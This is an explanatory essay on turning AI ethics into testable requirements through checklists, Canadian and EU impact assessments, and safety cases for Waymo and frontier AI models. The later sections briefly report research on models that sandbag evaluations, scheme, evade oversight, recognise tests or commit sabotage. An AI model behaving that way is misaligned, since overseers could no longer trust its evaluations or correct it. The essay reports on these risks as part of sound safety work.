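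The best argument for checklists is that they can give staff a recognised occasion to raise concerns. In the 2020 study, one participant said, "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who did speak up became an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried that speaking up could hurt their careers. If a concern is already on the checklist, raising it is part of the job. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

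Participants had seen something similar with accessibility, which means making products usable by disabled people. Once their company had an accessibility checklist, one person's request was enough to get a review, and in time teams began to hold back products that had problems. But accessibility rules are often precise. The international guidelines for websites, for example, require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A junior designer who has measured a ratio of 3 to 1 has a stronger case than one who feels that the team has not scrutinised its vision enough. An occasion to speak up may therefore work best when combined with a testable requirement.

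The Data Ethics Canvas, from the non-profit Open Data Institute, is a single page of questions, most of them prompts. *Brokering Ethics*, by Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, reports interviews with 22 people who had used it. The interviewees valued it for starting discussions, including with technical staff who had shown no interest in ethics. When colleagues asked why they were questioning a project, they could point to the page and say, "We're not just making this stuff up".

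Some projects then stopped, and others went ahead with safeguards or new entries in a list of risks. People who ran workshops with the canvas often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and several found that one to three hours was too short to work out what to do. One said that the canvas identifies a possible harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". This group was fairly sympathetic to the canvas, since most were champions of it and seven worked for the institute that publishes it. Two of the researchers also worked there part-time.

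Two interviewees had built their own versions with compulsory follow-up. At one organisation, a workshop using the canvas persuaded senior staff to introduce mandatory ethics activities, with strict rules requiring teams to act on the concerns they identify.

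## Impact assessments

Impact assessments include this kind of follow-up. The team commits to safeguards that match the risks it finds and usually sends the result to someone outside the team, such as a senior official or a regulator, who may be able to insist on changes.

### From an impact to a design change

Suppose a city is buying software that flags benefit claims for fraud investigators. An impact assessment will change that software only if four conditions are met.

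| Step | A good result | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the impact | Someone entitled to benefits could lose income during an investigation | The team thinks only about fraud the software might miss |
| Rate it | High | A team member who has never depended on benefits rates it as moderate |
| Choose a safeguard | Payments continue until an investigator closes the case | The team chooses staff training and leaves the software as it is |
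| Check the safeguard | Testers flag 100 test claims and see whether the payments continue | Nobody runs the test, or somebody runs it after launch |

A tester cannot check an impact rating, because running the software will not show whether a month without benefits is a "high" or "moderate" impact. The rating helps the team decide how much protection claimants should get. A testable requirement can appear at the third step. For example, a tester can easily check "Payments shall continue until an investigator closes the case", but has no obvious way to check "staff will treat flagged claims with care".

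A safeguard can also be testable but too far removed from the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of requiring that a face recognition model's predictive quality differ by no more than 10% between groups such as young Black women and older white men. A tester can check this limit, but it doesn't measure the distress and lost income of people the model repeatedly misrecognises.

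An assessment can also come too late to influence the design. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on government assessments in general, cites a study that found officials in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK tended to start assessing regulations late. The OECD found that Dutch officials had little room to consider alternatives by the time they completed the form. If the city starts its assessment after signing the contract, it can still retrain its investigators, but changing how the software scores claims may be expensive.

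### Canada's questionnaire and its score

Canada has the most explicit system for linking duties to impacts. Its rules, in force since 2019, cover software that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a permit or a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation at the start of the design phase. It answers them again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers match what it built, and then publishes the second version.

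Each answer can earn points. The last column of the table below gives invented scores for a system that ranks applications for a training grant.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Grant system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** | **92** |
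| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** | **60** |

The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. The grant system scored 92 of 169 points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III.

The tool deducts 15% from the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and otherwise deducts nothing. The grant team has 60 of 77 points, or 78%, so it gets no deduction. If it earned two more points, perhaps by consulting another group, it would reach 80.5%, and its risk score would fall from 92 to 78.2. That is 46% of the maximum, which would move the system down to Level II. The deduction would have the same effect on the level of any system with a risk score between 87 and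 99.

Many of the answers that produce this score are judgements. The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests, among other things. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which contains the rules, describes Level II impacts as moderate and likely reversible, and Level III impacts as high and possibly difficult to reverse. A missed training grant could fit either description. Suppose each step up the scale adds one point. If the team rated eight of the 20 impact questions one step lower, the system would score 84 points, just under 50%, and be at Level II without further mitigation.

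Under the instructions, a team that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For questions about risk, however, not knowing the answer lowers the rating, and teams know least at the start of a project, when they first complete the form. They can correct this in the second assessment, but by then the design is mostly settled.

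In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) warn that scores from such tools can look easier to interpret than they are and may create false confidence. The people who run Canada's tool call it a work in progress and have revised its questions and scoring several times, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

### Duties at each level

The level matters because it triggers duties. The main ones in the 2023 text of the directive are as follows.

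| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a way to verify completion |
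| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

For Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Government of Canada's 2025 guidance keeps the minimum of one expert for Levels II and III.

With the two extra mitigation points, the system in the grant example could therefore refuse applications without a person's involvement, and the department head would no longer have to approve the system.

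An auditor can check most of these duties. Either the department published an expert's review or it didn't, and the same goes for the signature of its head. These are personnel requirements in NASA's sense, since they apply to the department. The rule about the final decision also constrains the software, and an engineer could write it as a testable requirement:

> The system shall not send a refusal until an officer has opened the application and recorded a decision. *Test: submit 200 test applications that the system ranks as ineligible and leave them unopened for ten working days. The system passes if it sends no refusals.*

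The system could pass this test even if officers approve every recommendation after a two-second glance. Detecting that requires a different test, such as the one suggested earlier for recruiters, in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong.

At every level, a department must also have a process in place before launch for testing its data and model for unintended bias. It must keep the right to access and test software it buys from a supplier, which removes a common obstacle to verification. But the directive sets no limit on bias, so a department, like a team using Deon's checklist, can meet the duty to test without fixing what it finds. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of parliament that people who had to implement it were looking for "the bar that they'd need to meet", but "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

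The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes proposed questions for the questionnaire that show how much wording affects whether an answer can be tested. One was whether the system complies with a named accessibility standard. A tester can check the answer to this yes-or-no question because the standard contains detailed technical criteria. Another was whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeds its potential impacts. No test could settle that, because someone has to weigh faster service for most people against a serious loss for a few.

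### Compliance in Canada

By April 2024, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The share of required assessments this represents is hard to estimate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 entries in the register of AI systems that the government launched in November 2025. But 86% of those systems were for internal use, some were still in development, and the directive applies only to systems that help make decisions about people. The low number of assessments may reflect the directive's narrow scope as well as poor compliance.

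There are signs of poor compliance, however. The legal scholar Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, observes that departments are supposed to publish the assessments on a public portal and that some are there. The Treasury Board's 2024 review aimed to "increase and verify departmental compliance" and proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Treasury Board a signed summary before the system goes into use. The current instructions refer to a duty to approve assessments, so the government seems to have adopted at least that part. A signature makes someone accountable for the form but doesn't show that the answers are right.

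Das and colleagues found that the register mostly describes technical capabilities and obscures how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. Two of the directive's main duties concern human decisions and training, so an outsider reading the register would struggle to tell whether a department had met them. Das and colleagues warn that unless their design changes, such registers could become "a performative compliance exercise".

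### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which does not produce a score, before they first use a high-risk AI system. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and also to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific harms it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then report the results to a regulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its recent changes marked.

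The duty falls on the user of the system, not its developer, so the assessment often comes after the main design decisions. A hospital might discover that a triage system works badly for patients who speak little English. It could add interpreters or refuse to use the system, but only the supplier can retrain the model. The hospital could most easily turn the discovery into an engineering requirement if it made it before buying the system and wrote a limit on the error rate for those patients into the contract. The Act leaves detailed testing criteria for developers largely to separate technical standards.

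Organisations were due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Act's main requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

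The amendments also let organisations refer to, or copy from, a data protection impact assessment already carried out under privacy law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from another civil society organisation, is more favourable. ECNL had recommended cross-references, and it welcomes the continued requirement to assess the effect on fundamental rights. An assessment limited to data protection could miss the harm in the benefit software example, because the software could store every claimant's data lawfully and securely and still cut off the wrong people.

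The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for these assessments, and the Commission planned to issue guidelines with a template in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied high-risk AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment, based on 38 interviews in five countries, as Agence Europe reports. FRA found that many people in the field did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. It also found that self-assessments are often insufficient and leave room for minimal compliance, according to Riehle's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). So few interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a longer deadline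 will not be enough without better guidance.

Dutch public bodies have already tried a similar assessment, the FRAIA, in pilot projects. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) concluded that public bodies need to share what they learn, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing could also let one municipality reuse another's test if both use the software in the same way.

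### An international standard and the US federal rules

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives any organisation guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, what to record about the system and its data, which benefits and harms to consider, and who approves the result. It also advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive uses and scales for rating impacts. These mainly determine when a use needs closer examination, so they are not acceptance thresholds. An organisation could use its record of foreseeable failures to write several testable requirements, but it could also follow the guidance closely and document its concerns well without writing any.

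In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Each assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also include the results of an independent review and a record that someone has accepted the remaining risk. The memorandum gave agencies a year to apply these and other minimum practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

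The memorandum also requires testing before deployment, so an agency can test for the problems its assessment identifies. As in Canada, the agency has to decide for itself how good a result must be.

### Reviews at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* in 2022. A product team uses it to list the intended uses of a system and, for each one, the people it may affect and the possible benefits and harms. The team also considers failure and misuse, and writes down its first ideas for reducing each harm. It then identifies which goals in the company's Responsible AI Standard apply to the product.

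That last step can lead to a testable requirement. One of the fairness goals applies to systems that may work less well for some groups of people. The team must set targets for the minimum performance in every group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. A team building a speech recognition product might decide that the product must transcribe at least 90% of words correctly for speakers of each of ten accents, with a gap of no more than four percentage points between the best and the worst. Microsoft lets the team choose the figures but requires it to set them, while the company's fairness checklist only encourages teams to do so.

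Cases with potentially serious consequences go to a separate review of "sensitive uses". According to Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, 77% of the cases that received advice through this review in 2024 involved generative AI. This figure does not measure how many products changed or whether the changes worked.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and other product risks. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision that identifies the risks and lists requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team has to confirm that it has met those requirements. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still rely on human experts for new or complex problems.

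Automation could improve some parts of a review. Software can apply the same rule to every product, such as a ban on collecting location data by default, and keep a case open until the test results are submitted. But somebody has to recognise an unusual risk before it reaches an expert. If the product team describes a new feature as routine, the system may send back routine requirements, which the team can meet without addressing the risk. Some former employees told NPR they worried that faster approval would mean less scrutiny. Whether they were right depends on how well the system sorts the cases. Meta could check this by having experts review a random sample of the automatically decided cases without seeing what the system decided.

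Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, tried to make company assessments more useful by designing a template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They based it on the AI Act, an American risk management framework and an ISO standard. They then filled it in for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company and showed the report to eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts. The participants found that the report contained the information they needed and expected to use it to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. These responses suggest the template is usable, but the study ended before anyone could see whether the report changed the assistant.

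### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, question whether better forms would solve the main problem. They distinguish the harms people experience from the impacts an assessment records. Somebody has to decide which harms become impacts and how to express them. Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies will tend to prefer metrics that make sense inside the organisation, even if these are far from what people experience.

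The supplier of the benefit software, for example, might report the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent. This is a reasonable figure for a city that wants to use its investigators well. A claimant who was entitled to the money is more concerned about missing a rent payment. If claimants had taken part in the assessment, the city might have written a requirement like this:

> No more than one in 10,000 entitled claimants shall receive a payment late because the software flagged their claim. *Test: in a three-month trial with 100,000 entitled claimants, compare the payment dates with the investigators' final decisions. The software passes if no more than ten payments were late for this reason.*

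(The trial would need a way to pay people quickly if the software failed.) This requirement is as testable as the supplier's figure and much closer to the harm. Metcalf and colleagues' criticism is therefore about who chooses the quantity to test, not about testing itself, and their remedy is for affected people and different kinds of experts to share in that choice. *Assembling Accountability*, a longer Data & Society study of the same problem, adds that several other parts of an assessment process can fail, including public access and redress for people who are harmed.

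The legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts much of this criticism but still defends assessments. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he distinguishes two possible aims of a law on assessments. The first is to make companies consider harms early and reduce them. Selbst expects this to be difficult in the short term, because companies want to make money and avoid liability. A frank description of a possible harm could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives staff a reason to write vaguely.

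The second aim is to create records that regulators and others can learn from. This can succeed even if companies comply imperfectly. For example, a regulator who reads 50 assessments of hiring software may find that most companies measure selection rates but few look at disabled applicants, and could then write a more precise rule. Selbst also thinks that assessments could gradually change the culture of the technology industry, as the people who do this work gain influence and documentation becomes normal. On this view, an assessment with no testable requirements may still help someone else write them later.

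Canada offers some support for Selbst's second aim. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an immigration lawyer there uses the published assessments to understand software that affects decisions about his clients, including whether they can work or must live apart from their families. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* also draws on a trial in British healthcare to argue that assessments are a useful step from principles to practice. Neither example shows that a system became safer or fairer. The lawyer also relies on the assessments being public, which Canada requires but most companies do not offer.

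Publication and good evidence may still not be enough. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, write about a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. They think the most important question is how an organisation responds to the evidence an assessment produces. An assessment can recommend that a city change or abandon a system, but someone with authority over the project has to agree.

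## Safety cases

An impact assessment may recommend that a city abandon a system, but the system usually goes ahead unless someone with authority objects. A safety case reverses this default. Where the law requires one, the operator has to persuade a regulator that a plant or railway is safe enough before running it.

A safety case has four parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a bridge from what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. The context is the use and setting for which the claim holds.

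### From a hazard to a requirement

Suppose a hospital plans to use a language model that reads a patient's notes and proposes a drug dose, which a doctor then confirms or changes. The top claim of the safety case might be that the system is acceptably safe for adults on general wards, provided that a doctor confirms every dose. No single test could show this, so the team carries out a hazard analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The team lists what could go wrong and turns each item into a narrower claim.

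| What could go wrong | Narrower claim | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant suggests far too high a dose | No suggestion exceeds the hospital's limit for the drug | The software shall block any suggestion above that limit |
| It reads another patient's notes | Each suggestion comes from the right notes | The software shall stop if the name or birth date in the notes differs from the open record |
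| It uses an old list of limits | The limits are current | The software shall use a new list within one hour of publication |

Engineers try to eliminate a hazard first, and reduce its probability or severity if they can't. Here ordinary software enforces the limits, so the language model cannot exceed them however badly it reasons. That leaves doses that are below the limit but wrong for the patient, which need a statistical requirement:

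> The assistant shall suggest a harmful dose for fewer than one in 1,000 prescriptions. *Test: run it on 3,000 past prescriptions chosen at random from the general wards. Two pharmacists compare each suggestion with the patient's notes. The assistant passes if they find no harmful dose.*

If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the assistant would have about a 5% chance of making no harmful suggestions in 3,000 prescriptions. At five minutes per prescription, the two pharmacists would need 500 hours between them. Testing a limit of one in 10,000 would take ten times as long, and many hospitals could not afford the test.

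The team also has to write down reasons why the evidence might mislead, which safety engineers call "defeaters". Perhaps only 90 of the 3,000 prescriptions were for people with severe kidney disease, who may be harmed by an ordinary dose. An assistant that suggested a harmful dose to one in 50 of these patients would still have about a one in six chance of suggesting no harmful doses for the 90. Once the team has written down this doubt, it can turn it into another testable requirement, either by testing more prescriptions for such patients or by narrowing the context and requiring the assistant to refuse to suggest doses for them.

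The table also depends on the claim that the list of hazards is complete enough. The team can ask nurses, pharmacists and patients to look for gaps, but no test can show that none remain.

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

British nuclear operators have used safety cases since the 1960s, but the method spread after the 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July, workers there started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Escaping gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. The aim was to have operators work out the dangers of their own platforms, which a general rulebook might miss.

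In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, though that danger had been present in the design for decades. They had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway, and the work had become a paper exercise. When the contractor presented the task as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the defence ministry's team and its independent adviser accepted the work.

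Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the format encourages such failures. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to assume that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm. On the hospital ward, a team collecting support for its claim might test typical prescriptions, while a team looking for potential harm might enter a patient's weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms.

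Defeaters partly answer Leveson's criticism because they require the writers of a safety case to record objections to it. But writers who want the project to go ahead can choose objections they already know how to answer. It would help if people who gain nothing from approval chose the objections instead.

There is little evidence about whether safety cases reduce accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners about seven claimed benefits of safety cases. Much of the support they found came from experience and expert opinion. The surgical checklist at least had before-and-after studies with thousands of patients. On offshore platforms, regulation, equipment and management all changed after Piper Alpha, so it would be hard to attribute a fall in accidents to safety cases.

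Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries in 2016 and warned that safety cases had sometimes led to box-ticking. They thought healthcare should use safety cases mainly to set out risks, and less to show a regulator that those risks are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that an influential 2024 proposal for AI safety cases cites this review to show that the method is established in six industries.

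### Waymo's attentive driver

Self-driving cars provide the closest AI example with measurable criteria. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published much of the reasoning behind its safety case. One part deals with emergencies that other road users cause, such as a car running a red light. No driver can avoid every such crash, so Waymo had to decide how many its software must avoid. Its engineers built a computer model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, and used it to set an acceptance threshold. They compare the software with the model on collisions and serious injuries across simulated emergencies.

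In 2022 Waymo researchers tested the model driver and Waymo's software on reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which someone else had created the danger. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

"Safe" is on NASA's list of unverifiable words, but Waymo has turned it into a test with an object, a quantity, a threshold, conditions and a procedure. The main judgement is the choice of an attentive driver as the benchmark. The average driver, who is sometimes drunk or texting, would be easier to beat. Waymo built both the software and the model driver it is compared with, so outsiders need to check that the model does not react too slowly.

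Crash records provide a separate check. Waymo researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas. This evidence comes closer to validation than any simulation, but it was only available after the cars were on the road.

Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, published the framework of its safety case and told investors what share of the claims it had completed for its first route, from Dallas to Houston. Investors could use the percentage to estimate roughly when the lorries might launch, but not to judge how safe they were, because a case that is 99% complete might lack the most important piece of evidence.

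### Showing that a model cannot do the harm

Waymo can count crashes, compare them with a century of human driving and choose which cities its cars enter. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have none of these advantages. Millions of people use such a model for purposes the developer did not foresee, and the harms that worry researchers most have not happened yet.

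In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments that a developer might make to show that a model is safe. It could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Early work concentrated on inability, the simplest of these arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case in which the developer shows that a model has not crossed a series of capability "red lines", with the caveat that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

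In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide attacks into familiar and novel ones. For familiar attacks, they describe scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They reason that a model that can't help with the easiest dangerous scenarios is unlikely to be of much concern in harder ones.

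Nobody can test this claim on a real power station, so Goemans and colleagues use security exercises instead, in which the contestant has to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to score, because the contestant either finds the string or doesn't. To set the threshold, evaluators measure how well non-experts and "cybersecurity apprentices", the next level up, do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve six of 40 exercises on average and apprentices solve 18. The claim then fails if non-experts who use the model solve 18 or more, though a cautious developer might set the threshold at 12.

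The stated doubts are serious. Evaluators under commercial pressure could choose exercises that the model does badly on. They might fail to bring out its full ability, which can rise sharply with better prompts, extra tools or further training. A future model might also underperform on purpose ("sandbagging"). Goemans and colleagues suggest independent reviews, and conservative thresholds to allow for missed ability.

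The lower half of this case is as testable as the requirements for the dose assistant. At the top of the case, Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk, because nobody can yet calculate such a risk reliably. They also treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that probabilities might be more realistic. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

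An inability claim is also an unusual requirement, because engineers seldom try to keep a product bad at something. A model that fails the test may still be safe to release, but the developer needs another argument, usually that its safeguards will work.

A second inability argument is that a model cannot scheme, meaning that it cannot secretly pursue aims its developers did not intend. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of how well models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation. None of the models they tested had a worrying level of either ability.

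### Evidence that expires

A result like that applies only to the models tested, and the next model may succeed where they failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracks progress on software tasks by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a developer that set its danger threshold at twice its current model's time horizon would reach it in under four months, and one that set it at ten times would reach it in about a year.

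Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, but not how much more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Anthropic had set a limit of 40 hours, this measurement could not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

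In June, METR (2026) ran a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, from evidence that included past trends and some information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. The conclusions may well be right, but outsiders would find them much harder to check than a score on a fixed set of tasks.

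METR has since added longer tasks, which take a lot of work to make. Having three specialists attempt each of forty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work before any model could be tested. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person, and a model might master the tasks within months. A testable requirement needs a practical procedure, but this one takes more work as models become more capable.

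AI may take longer to master tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. But the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. The threshold is less exact because human graders have to score these designs.

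Evidence that supports a safety case can stop doing so as models improve. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose a low risk of helping someone make biological weapons. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes much more than knowledge. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

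### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI developers for examining a finished model, finding nothing alarming and calling this a safety case. They would object even if the tests remained effective indefinitely. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

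Their alternative starts before training. To limit help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, a developer would first consider which dangerous material is in the training data. Because it can't remove all of it, it would then train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protections. Finally, someone responsible for the risk would decide whether to accept what remains. Each step gives engineers something to build, whereas an inability test mainly helps managers decide whether to release the model.

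Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning of existing cases. In the cyber template, for instance, the claim about novel attacks rests on evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument connecting the two. This criticism is fair, because a plan to take the model offline shows that the developer could respond to a new kind of attack, but the attack might be over before the model is offline. Goemans and colleagues list this doubt themselves and leave the answer to a fuller case.

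Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional approach is hard to apply. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot plan for them beforehand. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed since the safety case was written. Developers therefore need late tests as well as early hazard analysis. Feakins and colleagues admit that deriving safety requirements is among the hardest parts of the work, partly because frontier AI lacks the established standards that carmakers can use. Their worked example uses evidence from published research on various models, so it does not show how well the approach would work for one real product.

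In 2025, Habli and colleagues also proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which covers both narrow and general-purpose AI. A balanced case weighs safety alongside concerns such as privacy and equity, an integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical reasoning, and a grounded one follows established safety practice. The proposal builds on AMLAS, an earlier method for passing safety requirements from a whole system down to its machine learning component. In one AMLAS example, software has to detect people at a road crossing and draw a box around each person. The box must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person.

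That is an exact requirement, and the team can trace it to a hazard. For the ethical claims higher in the BIG argument, such as a fair distribution of benefits and risks, someone still has to choose what "fair" means.

Many developers avoid that choice by arguing that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues observe that the older system is often a person or a program that nobody certified. "No worse than before" is easy to turn into a threshold, but it can preserve a bad standard. Waymo avoided this problem by using an attentive driver as its benchmark instead of an average one.

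### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public documents of this kind for frontier models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Two other Anthropic staff members reviewed the pilot, and METR published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

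The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has the structure of a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, much like the dose assistant's claim about its list of hazards. A limitations section lists doubts, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The claims use terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A tester could check some of the supporting evidence, but there is no agreed probability at which "somewhat unlikely" becomes false.

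The threshold for automated research is more specific. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says a model crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. To check this, someone has to decide how to measure progress and how much of any speed-up comes from the model. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Whether that meets the February threshold depends on the baseline, and the company had already changed the threshold by August.

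METR's reviews have been independent enough to disagree. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A record of safe use is evidence, but the Nimrod safety case also relied on one, which covered thirty years rather than a few weeks.

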